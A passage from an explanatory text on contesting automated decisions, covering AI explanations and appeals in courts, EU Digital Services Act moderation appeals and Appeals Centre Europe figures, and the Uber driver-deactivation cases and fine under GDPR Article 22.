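Explanations therefore made people less inclined to appeal. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, both groups with explanations still leaned slightly towards appealing, with averages just above the midpoint of 4. The averages don't show how many people changed their minds. Everyone might have become a little less determined, or about one person in six might have moved from the top of the scale to the bottom (0.93 ÷ 6 is about 0.16). These two patterns would lead to very different numbers of appeals.

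A real appeal can involve fees, deadlines and months of worry, so many people who gave a 5 or 6 when asked if they would appeal might never file one. On the other hand, someone who had lost her home or her job might be much harder to placate than someone imagining the loss. Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), an evidence review, found no study of how people were affected when an AI-assisted process sorted, advised on or decided their cases in a UK justice setting. The evaluations it found examined the experience of the people operating the systems.

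The explanations also covered only the AI's part in the ruling. As with Aisha and the loan officer, a litigant might receive a perfect account of the AI's reasoning and still not know how it affected the judge's decision.

### Hopeless appeals and good ones

The fall in people's intention to appeal could be good if it comes from people who would lose. They would avoid spending money on a hopeless appeal, and courts would have more time for other appeals. But an explanation might also discourage people whose appeals would succeed. The average intention to appeal doesn't show which group was discouraged, because it combines the two.

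Suppose a court rules against 1,000 people and 100 of the rulings are wrong. Without explanations, 60% of the people who received wrong rulings appeal, and so do 60% of the others. With explanations, the number of appeals falls from 600 to 400. The table shows three ways this could happen, assuming an appeal succeeds if the ruling was wrong and fails if it was right.

| | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 right rulings | All appeals | Share that succeed |
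|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 540 | 600 | 10% |
| Explanations deter only hopeless appeals | 60 | 340 | 400 | 15% |
| Explanations deter everyone equally | 40 | 360 | 400 | 10% |
| Explanations mainly deter good appeals | 20 | 380 | 400 | 5% |

The overall appeal rate falls from 60% to 40% in all three cases, but the number of wrong rulings that the court corrects could stay at 60 or fall to 20. Most of the rulings in this example are right, so the overall rate mainly reflects the behaviour of people who should have lost, and a large drop in appeals against wrong rulings would hardly affect it.

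In the court experiment, a process explanation lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points and an outcome explanation lowered it by 0.93. The process explanation gave only general information about the system, so a litigant could not learn from it that the AI had misread a date in her file or that her own case was weak. The outcome explanation described how the system had reached its recommendation in her case. The small difference between the two effects suggests that people were not mainly learning that their own cases were hopeless, since the outcome explanation should then have had a much larger effect.

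It is reasonable to trust a ruling more after learning that the system behind it is careful, provided the description is true. But a careful system can still be wrong about a particular person, and general reassurance would discourage that person from appealing too. The clue therefore suggests that explanations deter everyone more or less equally.

According to UCD Smurfit School, the feeling that the court had treated people with respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and higher trust. Researchers usually estimate such shares from participants' own ratings, so this does not prove that respect caused the rise in trust. If it did, explanations would raise trust whether or not the ruling was correct, because a court can explain a wrong ruling as respectfully as a right one.

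Respectful or fair treatment can make people less inclined to protest a decision even when no AI is involved. Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) asked 239 people to imagine being the defendant in a criminal hearing before a single judge, with either a fair or an unfair procedure. Those who imagined the fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling. Psychologists call this the fair process effect. It is valuable when it makes people more willing to accept a correct ruling against them, but it could also lead them to accept a mistake.

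The same study found that the procedure had a smaller and statistically insignificant effect on trust among people who largely attributed the outcome of their case to external causes. A litigant who knows that the court has the wrong date for her payment might well see her loss this way, and a polite explanation might do little to reassure her. This gives some reason for optimism about people who already know about the mistake, but it would not help someone like Ruth, who has no idea that her file contains one.

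Yurrita and colleagues use the term "appropriate fairness perceptions" for fairness ratings that are high when a system is fair. As with appropriate reliance, researchers cannot tell whether a high rating is appropriate unless they know whether the system is fair. Similarly, they cannot judge a fall in appeals unless they know which decisions were wrong.

### How to tell the difference

An experiment could adapt the earlier loan design, which mixes right and wrong refusals, to a court dispute over a tenant's deposit. Each participant would play the tenant and receive a tenancy agreement, a deadline for the last rent payment and a dated receipt. The court would then let the landlord keep the deposit, ruling that the rent was late. In half of the cases, the receipt confirms this. In the other half, the tenant paid on time, but the AI misread the date when it prepared the case for the judge.

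The researchers would randomly give participants one of four kinds of letter:

- The ruling without an explanation.
- A process explanation: "The AI compares payment records with the terms of the tenancy and passes its findings to the judge."
- An outcome explanation: "The AI recommended this ruling because your last payment was late."
- An outcome explanation with the recorded facts: "Your payment was due on 5 May and our record shows that you paid on 12 May."

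Participants would then choose whether to appeal, using real money. If an appeal cost £1 and a successful one paid £2, appealing would be worthwhile on average only when the ruling was more likely to be wrong than right. A reviewer who did not know which letter a participant had received would compare the receipt with the court's record and reverse the wrong rulings. The researchers would calculate the effect of each explanation separately for the two kinds of ruling:

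effect on good appeals = appeal rate with explanation − appeal rate without it, for wrong rulings

effect on hopeless appeals = appeal rate with explanation − appeal rate without it, for right rulings

If an explanation only spared people hopeless appeals, they would file fewer of those and at least as many good ones. If it reduced both equally, it would simply have made people more compliant. The letter with the recorded facts seems the most likely to help the tenant, since it gives her a date to compare with her receipt. The process explanation seems the least likely to help, because it contains nothing about her own payment.

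The experiment would need more people than one that measures only the average. With appeal rates near 50% and n people in each group, the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 1 ÷ √n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, that difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error. A comparison of one explanation with no explanation involves four groups, so the required numbers are:

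| True difference between the two effects | People in each group | Total for four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 196 | 784 |
| 10 percentage points | 784 | 3,136 |

Testing all three explanations at once would double the number of groups to eight, which may be one reason to start with a single explanation, preferably the kind a court or bank plans to use.

The design would still make mistakes unusually easy to find. A tenant with a receipt can check a date, but she may be unable to tell that a model gives too much weight to a previous dispute. Researchers should therefore include some wrong rulings with this kind of error, which only an expert could identify. A clear explanation might reduce appeals against those rulings even if it increased appeals against rulings with a wrong date. Participants might also become suspicious if they learned that half of the rulings were wrong,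 while real litigants usually don't know how often a court makes mistakes.

A court could avoid some of this artificiality by sending explanations to a randomly chosen half of real litigants. Random selection would give the two halves a similar number of wrong rulings, even if nobody could identify them. The court could compare the number of successful appeals in each half. If explanations deterred only hopeless appeals, the half that received them would file fewer appeals but win about as many. Fewer successful appeals in that half would suggest that explanations had discouraged people who should have won.

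The comparison would depend on how well the court of appeal recognised mistakes. If its judges also trusted the AI too much, they would count some good appeals as hopeless. Explanations could also help people argue their cases better, so the number of successful appeals might stay the same even if some people with good cases gave up. To check for such people, the court could have independent experts review a random sample of the rulings that nobody appealed.

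## Content moderation appeals: an experiment and the record of the platforms

Social media platforms already handle far more appeals than any court. In content moderation, a platform that decides a post or an account breaks its rules may remove the post, show it to fewer people or suspend the account. Algorithms flag some of the material, users report more of it, and human moderators review many of the cases. The decision subject is the person whose post or account the platform restricts. Unlike Ruth, who had no idea that her file contained someone else's debt, she usually knows the facts because she wrote the post herself. But she may not know which rule the platform thinks she broke, or whether anyone will read her objection.

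### Appeals that did not improve users' opinions

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, report a large online experiment on how users experience contesting an unfavourable moderation decision. They compared different forms of appeal with no appeal, and measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy people found the decision and how much control they felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these perceptions.

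In the experiment about Kim's loan, by contrast, the right to contest did raise procedural fairness, although participants still thought it gave her little influence. The two experiments covered different decisions and questions, so they don't directly contradict each other.

The appeals that participants wrote in the moderation experiment suggest one reason for its result. Participants disputed the decision itself, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, to automating it, and to the system's inconsistency. A reviewer who compares one post with one rule can decide whether the post broke the rule, but that won't satisfy someone who thinks the rule shouldn't exist or who has seen the platform leave up many similar posts.

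The experiment measured opinions rather than corrected decisions, so it does not show that appeals are useless. *Configuration and control in social media systems* (Vaccaro, 2020), a dissertation that includes this research, also reports other experiments in which control settings made users more satisfied whether or not the settings worked. Because a fake control can raise satisfaction and an appeal can fail to, satisfaction is a poor guide to whether users have any control.

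Even a successful appeal can leave the cause of a mistake unfixed. *Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook suspended the account of Lance Brown Eyes under a policy requiring real names. Its automated systems were suspending Native American users with surnames like his. He got his name back, and many others appealed too, but Facebook changed the system only after the community went to the press.

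Vaccaro and colleagues then held nine design workshops with 33 people from three groups that moderation had often harmed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. In their designs, participants asked for better representation of people like them, better communication and more compassion. Vaccaro and colleagues use "contestability" to mean the power to shape how a system makes decisions, which goes beyond disputing a single decision. Their definition includes complaints that Huang and Grote would treat as questions of justification.

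### What platforms in the European Union must provide

One case discussed in the workshops was Francie Latour's. After a man directed a racist insult at her two young sons in a grocery shop, she wrote about it on Facebook, repeating his words. Facebook deleted her post within 20 minutes, with a brief message that it violated the company's standards.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires platforms to give users more than this. Under Article 17, platforms must provide a statement of reasons for decisions such as removing a post or suspending an account. The statement must cover the facts behind the decision, the rule the platform relied on and why the content broke it, any use of automation, and how to seek a review. A statement to someone in Latour's position might read, "We removed your post because it contains a racial slur, which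 our rules on hate speech prohibit. Our software detected the slur and removed the post automatically. You can complain to us, take the dispute to a certified body or go to court."

If the platform's rules allow people to quote an insult to condemn it, she would now know to argue that she did this.

Under Article 20, she would have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision if her complaint gives it sufficient grounds. It may not decide the complaint solely by automated means, even if the original removal was fully automated. This guarantees some human involvement but not independent judgment, since a moderator who sees the software's decision may defer to it.

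Article 21 lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. The platform must engage with this body in good faith, but its rulings are not binding. She can also go to court, and she keeps any rights under data protection law, such as those Uber drivers have used to challenge automatic deactivation. A platform that neglects its duties under the Act can be fined up to 6% of its global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

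The Act has improved users' position. Before it took effect, objections to a ban often went unheard, according to *50 million times right*, from the German technology site heise online. Latour had no comparable rights in the United States, where the law largely shields platforms from lawsuits over moderation.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions, not to remove content reported as illegal. This is an important limit on the procedure, because it means most appeals are about whether a platform applied its own rule correctly. If the rule prohibited every use of a slur, a reviewer who applied it faithfully would reject Latour's appeal, because her complaint would be about the rule itself.

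### What happened to 12,400 disputes

The most detailed figures on outcomes come from Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when people and organisations sent the centre more than 24,000 disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning that they fell within the centre's remit and contained enough information.

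The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content and checks whether the decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, including any exceptions the platform makes on human rights grounds. Where it could do this, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. But that average combines very different complaints:

| Complaint | Eligible disputes | Rulings after reviewing the content | Ruled against the platform |
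|---|---|---|---|
| The platform suspended my account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| The platform removed my content | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left up harmful content | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

About three-quarters of the reviewed cases came from people or organisations who wanted the platform to take down content, usually someone else's. The content may have harmed them, as a threat harms its target, but they were not contesting a restriction on their own speech. The rates of 52% and 35% apply to people whose content or accounts the platform had restricted.

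The 35% is based on a tiny fraction of the account disputes. The Centre asks for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules, and platforms usually fail to supply it. Some claim they can't find it, and others send something else, such as the text of the user's profile. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 account disputes. A user who doesn't know which post led to the suspension can't defend that post, and the independent reviewer couldn't examine it when the platform didn't supply it.

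If the content doesn't arrive within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour. It issued 7,378 of these, 72% of all its decisions. Counting them as reversals would raise the reversal rate from 59% to 88%, even though nobody had judged whether those platform decisions were right.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), which covers its first ten months, states that more than three-quarters of over 1,500 rulings overturned the platform's decision. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* explains that not all of these rulings found the platform wrong. It also notes that the Centre began with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, a body Meta created and funded to review its moderation decisions. The high overturn rate doesn't suggest that this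 grant has made the Centre lenient towards platforms, though the Centre also has an interest in showing that its service is worth using.

A ruling has an effect only if the platform acts on it, and the Centre still doesn't receive consistent information about whether platforms do. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that, in the period to August 2025, Meta had implemented about half of the Centre's decisions in cases where it responded. Known implementation is lower for the more than 1,000 cases of suspected hate speech submitted by three civil society groups. The Centre ruled against the platforms in 68% of these cases but knows of only a handful of rulings that the platforms have implemented.

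Some users did get a wrong decision changed. A photographer in Czechia submitted a dispute in December 2025 after Facebook removed an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules required. The Centre recommended restoring the photo for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. TikTok accepted a ruling that a Romanian user should not have lost an account over a post, because the post had not degraded anyone from a protected group. In both cases the reviewer could see the content and compare it with a specific rule.

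### From 1,000 removals to the posts restored

Most disputes end before they reach a body like the Centre. According to the European Commission, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own systems in the Act's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

The Commission's announcement doesn't include the total number of decisions or the share that platforms automated. The number of appeals alone isn't enough to calculate an appeal rate, so the example below assumes that users appeal 10% of removals.

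If platforms rejected 70% of the 165 million appeals, they rejected about 58 million a year. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes at the next stage, received about 24,000 in a year, or very roughly one for every 2,400 rejected appeals. This overstates the share that reached the Centre, because the 24,000 includes ineligible disputes and those about content left up. However, the estimate leaves out disputes taken to the other certified bodies.

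| Step | Rate | Source of the rate | Out of 1,000 removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users appeal to the platform | 10% | Assumption | 100 |
| The platform restores the post | 30% of appeals | European Commission | 30 |
| Users go to the Centre | 1 in 2,400 of the 70 rejected appeals | Estimate above | 0.03 |
| The Centre sees the post and rules for the user | About 17% (a third × 52%) | Appeals Centre Europe | 0.005 |
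| The platform follows the ruling | About 50% | RTÉ | 0.0025 |

The platforms' own complaint systems therefore account for nearly all of the 30 restored posts. On these assumptions, the Centre's reviews add about one restored post for every 400,000 removals. Default decisions might add a few more, but not enough to change this conclusion.

Some of the rates don't match the example exactly. The 30% covers account suspensions and reduced visibility as well as removals. *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, 35% of 16 million challenges to content removals by TikTok and Meta in the second half of 2024 succeeded. That rate would raise the number of restored posts from 30 to 35. The 50% applies only to Meta, and only to the rulings it responded to.

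The assumed appeal rate matters far more:

posts restored = 1,000 × appeal rate × 0.30

If users appealed only 1% of removals, they would get three posts back. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Sarah Myers West in which 230 of 519 social media users, or 44%, had appealed. At that rate, users would get 133 posts back. But people who answer a survey about moderation probably care about it more than most, and each may have lost many posts without appealing every time.

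### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Users choose which decisions to appeal, so the appealed decisions are not a random sample. A 30% reversal rate therefore does not mean that platforms get 30% of all their decisions wrong. The next table shows three ways that 1,000 removals could lead to 100 appeals and 30 reversals, assuming that reviewers always reach the right answer.

| Wrong removals | Users who appeal a wrong removal | Users who appeal a right removal | Reversal rate | True error rate |
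|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 70 of 950 (7%) | 30% | 5% |
| 300 | 30 of 300 (10%) | 70 of 700 (10%) | 30% | 30% |
| 500 | 30 of 500 (6%) | 70 of 500 (14%) | 30% | 50% |

The top row seems most natural, since people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. But the bottom row is also possible. A spammer who depends on his posts for income might appeal every removal, while an ordinary user who has lost a harmless joke might not bother.

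The appeals alone leave the error rate almost completely open. The 30 reversals prove that at least 3% of the removals were wrong. The 70 rejected appeals prove that at least 7% were right, so at most 93% were wrong. In general, if a is the appeal rate and r is the reversal rate:

a × r ≤ error rate ≤ 1 − a × (1 − r)

Even these limits are less reliable because reviewers also make mistakes. A platform might restore a post that broke its rules because that is easier than arguing, or reject a valid complaint after a hasty review. To measure the error rate properly, independent reviewers would need to examine a random sample of all removals, including those nobody appealed.

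The same problem affects the Centre's figures, because an organisation may choose the clearest examples to submit. After a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, a non-profit organisation called Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist content on Instagram. Many concerned comments that compared Black players to monkeys, which Meta's rules forbid. The Centre ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed. This is strong evidence that Instagram left up content it should have removed, but not that Instagram is wrong every time it leaves up a comment. Platforms add further selection when they supply the content in some disputes and not in others.

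Selected cases can still help find faults that affect many people. Lyons and colleagues point out that reviews of individual decisions may miss such faults, and that in government an ombudsman can investigate them. Some groups that use the Centre are trying to do something similar, including digiQ, a Slovak association that submitted hate speech that the platforms' filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all. The Centre ruled against the platforms in 84% of the digiQ cases it reviewed. That figure doesn't show how much Slovak hate speech the platforms miss overall, but it gives the platforms and regulators a specific problem to investigate.

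### Why people don't appeal

A low appeal rate might mean that most decisions are right, that users accept them once they have read the reasons, or that the loss is too small to be worth the trouble. Users who disagree with a decision may also not appeal because they don't know how to or don't expect an answer. Some of the 245 people in Myers West's survey who had chosen not to appeal gave these reasons. Those who did appeal often had the same problems. Some learned from the platform that they could appeal but not how, and others never got a reply or couldn't reach a human.

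Appealing can be difficult even for people whose accounts matter a great deal to them. *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok content* (Are) studied users who had lost posts or accounts, including activists, sex workers and sex educators, and found worrying loopholes in the platforms' automated appeals. These users had strong reasons to appeal, so a low success rate among them wouldn't show that the platforms' decisions were right.

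The number of disputes also depends on whether people know they can bring one. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms do too little to tell users about dispute bodies, although the Act requires them to. It received only eight eligible disputes about Pinterest in about seven months, and has suggested how Pinterest could inform its users more clearly. In March 2026 the Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes as in April 2025, but platforms are unlikely to have become that much worse. Over the same period, the Centre began accepting disputes about Instagram and account suspensions, and organisations started sending it large numbers of cases.

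A better statement of reasons might help with some of this, and the Act is partly based on that hope. However, neither the European Commission nor Appeals Centre Europe sorts its results by what the platform told the user, so their figures can't show whether fuller reasons changed who appealed or who won. The Centre does sort its results by policy, and it ruled for the user in 65% of the removals it reviewed under policies on restricted goods and services, compared with 43% for harassment and bullying. But the difference could come from the rules themselves, the quality of the software, or the kinds of people who complained.

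A platform could test whether fuller explanations help people reverse wrongful removals by running the kind of randomised trial suggested earlier for courts. It would compare a statement that quotes the exact words that broke the rule with one that only names the rule. The platform would need to count the posts correctly restored per 1,000 removals, because the share of appeals that succeed could be misleading. If the fuller statement raised appeals from 100 to 150 and restored posts from 30 to 40, the success rate would fall from 30% to about 27%, even though ten more posts had been restored.

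## Uber's automatic deactivation of drivers and the right to contest in European law

Drivers who lose their Uber accounts immediately lose their income from the platform. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million. It concluded that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software in Europe monitored how people drove and how passengers rated them, and could close an account before staff had reviewed the case. Uber disputes part of this conclusion and has appealed.

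According to the authority's announcement, quoted in Paganini's *When the Algorithm Fires You* (2026), Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and made the deactivation permanent if the ratings stayed low. The signs of fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them, as Reuters reported in CNA's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

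Either signal can mislead. Suppose a driver takes three long routes in one evening because a bridge is closed. The software compares each route with the shortest one on the map, records three detours and suspends him. To contest the suspension, he needs to know which trips the software counted, and someone at Uber has to check whether the bridge was closed.

Ratings leave even less room for error. If the minimum is an average of 4.6 stars over the last 100 trips, a driver with 90 five-star ratings and 10 one-star ratings is exactly on the limit:

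(90 × 5 + 10 × 1) ÷ 100 = 4.6

If one more passenger had been angry instead of happy, his rating would have dropped to 4.56. That passenger might have had a good reason, or might have blamed him for the traffic.

### What Uber told the drivers

Four drivers who challenged their removal in Amsterdam had each received a message that Uber had deactivated their account for fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, three of the messages gave no details, while the fourth described what the driver had supposedly done. Uber told all four that the decision was final. Its privacy notice said that it used automated decision-making to deactivate users who committed fraud, but the drivers could not tell from this whether software had decided their own cases.

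In 2020, the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It extended the complaint in 2021. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists the information drivers received and the automated decisions to disconnect them among the complaint's subjects. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam.

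Other drivers, many from the United Kingdom, went to court in Amsterdam instead. In March 2021, the district court ruled against the four drivers. It accepted Uber's explanation that specialist staff had investigated each fraud signal and that two staff members had to agree before Uber closed an account, as De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* explains.

A month later, the same court ordered Uber to restore another group's accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had not defended the case, so the court ruled by default. The order shows a judge can reverse a deactivation, but it is poor evidence about whether these drivers had cheated, because nobody tested the facts.

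### Two reviewers in Kraków

The four drivers appealed under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

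Losing an account clearly had a significant enough effect on a driver, so the dispute was about whether the decisions were "solely" automated. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided that Uber had not shown this to be much more than a "purely symbolic act", as WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, puts it. Uber had given no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a warning and the fate of the account depended on the conversation.

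The court therefore found that three of the four decisions were solely automated and broke Article 22. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible. He was also the only one whose message described his behaviour.

European regulators' guidelines on Article 22 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. A National Law Review commentary on the Uber fine adds that the reviewer needs enough information to depart from the system's recommendation. In Daniel's case, the reviewer would need to see the trips and the road closure as well as the word "fraud". A draft that the Dutch authority published in 2025 would also require reviewers to overrule the system when the case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

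Reviewers also need time. A reviewer who must clear 200 fraud signals in an eight-hour shift has 2.4 minutes for each, which is hardly enough to check whether a bridge was closed, let alone call the driver.

Uber's rule that two employees must agree is more useful the more independently they work. If each reviewer caught half of the wrong signals and they worked independently, a quarter would get past both. If they looked at the same screen and trusted the same software, the second would tend to miss whatever the first had missed, and up to half could get through. The car experiment described earlier, in which people abandoned correct answers after seeing an AI's recommendation, gives some reason to expect this.

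The figures that the court wanted would help to distinguish a real review from a symbolic one. Suppose that 5% of fraud signals are wrong. The chance that 100 signals contain no mistake at all is then:

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

A team that confirmed all 100 would almost certainly have removed someone wrongly. In practice nobody knows the 5% figure, so a company or regulator could add some signals it knows are false to the reviewers' work and count how many they reject. A high rejection rate alone would prove little, since the reviewers could be rejecting correct signals too.

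Even when a review under Article 22 is real, the company that made the decision carries it out. The company has a month to tell the person what it has done about the request, and can take two more months if the case is complex or it has many requests. A user who disputes a content removal under the Digital Services Act can at least take the case to an outside body.

### When a human decides but the score matters most

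Because of the interview, the fourth driver lost his claim under Article 22 and was also denied an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to learn whether an organisation has made automated decisions about them and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Amsterdam court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a human formally makes. He notes that the Austrian authority had granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated.

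His objection seems right in practice. A driver who gets a proper review is better off than one who gets none, but he still needs to know what information the reviewer got from the software. Aisha is in the same position if a loan officer makes the final decision on her mortgage.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, narrowed this gap in December 2023. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy when she asked what information it had used and how that information was weighted. It also argued that lenders made the decisions and SCHUFA only advised them.

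The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender that made the decision couldn't explain the score, and the agency, which could, would have no duty to do so.

The case involved two organisations, but its reasoning seems to extend to a single company whose staff nearly always follow a fraud score produced by its own software, though how strongly they must rely on the score is still open to argument. According to Mondaq, the Dutch authority relied on this reasoning when it fined Uber, and required human intervention to be able to change the outcome.

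### What the explanation must contain

The Amsterdam court ordered Uber to tell the three successful drivers which factors it had taken into account and their relative weight "at an aggregate level". The information had to be complete enough for each driver to understand the reasons for the decision. The first requirement could produce something close to a global explanation. If Daniel learned that detours generally count for more than cancelled trips, he still would not know to mention the bridge. The second requirement would help him because it covers the reasons for the decision in his own case.

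In February 2025, the Court of Justice gave a fuller answer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible and easily accessible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would meet this requirement.

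The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, and it has the same weakness. Consider two letters that Daniel might receive:

- "If you had made fewer long trips, we would not have suspended your account."
- "We suspended your account because your trips at 18:10, 19:25 and 20:40 on 4 May were over 40% longer than the shortest route. Two such trips would not have led to a suspension."

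Both describe a change that would have altered the result. Only the second gives him something to check against the road closure.

The Court also stated that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their views and contest the decision. This gives Daniel an argument against the first letter, since he can't contest an accusation about unidentified trips. Article 15 separately entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and it makes sense to ask for this along with the explanation. A copy of Ruth's file, for example, would have shown her the other customer's debt.

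Companies often reply that the logic is a trade secret. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, an organisation that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't bar access as a general rule whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Under this approach, the Houston teachers, who couldn't examine EVAAS because its owner kept the code secret, would have had a judge look at the material first, though they might still not have seen all of it.

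Uber had made the same argument in Amsterdam, warning that disclosure could help drivers evade its fraud checks and benefit competitors. The court found that these risks did not justify withholding everything, since Uber could disclose part of the information and still protect its secrets.

In October 2023, the district court found that Uber had still not complied with the order to explain its decisions in the cases of two drivers, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal. This account comes from *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers. Uber had sent more details of the human review, which the appeal court had already dismissed, but nothing about the factors or logic the software had used. The penalty was €4,000 a day, so the €584,000 total covers 146 days of delay. The judge refused to cap the penalty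 and thought that Uber might be withholding information on purpose.

In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land. The Court of Justice had ruled on the agency's scores nearly two years earlier.

### Drivers who work around the rules

In warning about evasion, Uber assumes that drivers won't try to get around the system if they don't know how it works. Information systems research on algorithmic management (the use of software to assign, monitor and evaluate work) gives reason to doubt this.

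For *Hands on the Wheel*, Möhlmann and Zalmanson (2017) interviewed Uber drivers in London and New York and studied posts on a drivers' forum. The drivers speculated about how the software assigned trips and set prices, and acted on their theories. Some arranged to log off together so that the software would detect a shortage and raise fares. Others avoided shared rides by accepting the first passenger and going offline before the app could add a second.

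In a later, larger study in *MIS Quarterly*, *Algorithmic Management of Work on Online Labor Platforms*, Möhlmann, Zalmanson and colleagues (2021) combined drivers' accounts with interviews with Uber executives and engineers. They distinguish algorithmic matching, which pairs drivers with passengers, from algorithmic control, which monitors and steers what drivers do. Both created tensions over how to do the work, what it paid, and whether drivers belonged to the company or were simply traders in a market. Drivers responded partly like traders, by seeking their own advantage, and partly like members of an organisation.

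These studies cover far more than deactivation, and because they are qualitative, they can't show how many drivers used each tactic. They do suggest that drivers still try to game the system when its workings are secret, but have to guess how it works. A driver who guesses wrong could be mistaken for a fraudster. Uber treated accepting trips without intending to complete them as a sign of fraud, and in the data this could look much like accepting trips and then dropping them to protect earnings.

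Working around a rule is also a poor substitute for disputing a decision. It may help a driver avoid the next suspension, as recourse helps an applicant get the next loan, but only if the driver's account is still open. *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) reports a similar pattern on a platform for skilled freelancers that had made its rating system opaque. Some workers experimented to find out what would raise their scores, while others limited their activity on the platform to avoid lowering them.

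A company has good reason to hide some things. If Uber announced that it ignores detours of up to 39%, dishonest drivers would take detours of 39%. But Daniel needs only the times of the three trips, not the exact limit, and those times would do little to help a driver who really did take a needless detour cheat again.

### The fine and Uber's reply

The French complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, over the information Uber gave drivers, and €290 million in 2024, over transfers of their data outside the European Union. On 17 August 2026, the Dutch authority decided to fine Uber a further €824,990,000. It found that Uber had breached Article 22 and had not adequately told drivers about the automated decisions. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) identifies the second breach as a violation of Articles 13 and 14. These require organisations to provide such information without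 waiting for a request, which matters because drivers who don't know that software removed them are unlikely to ask how it works.

The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover of €44.5 billion in 2025. The maximum is 4%, or about €1.78 billion.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It says its policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions, and that the authority examined practices Uber ended years ago. The authority agrees that Uber has stopped the violations, but they disagree about what happened before that, which the appeal will have to settle.

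| Type of deactivation | Uber's position | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, for suspected fraud | Usually brief | No human involvement (Dutch authority) |
| Permanent, for suspected fraud | Always after human review | Review not shown to be more than symbolic for three of four drivers (Court of Appeal) |
| Permanent, for low ratings | Never automated | Sometimes automated (Dutch authority) |

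Uber also points out that it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one of the roughly four years in question and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have been much more common. The authority has not published a total.

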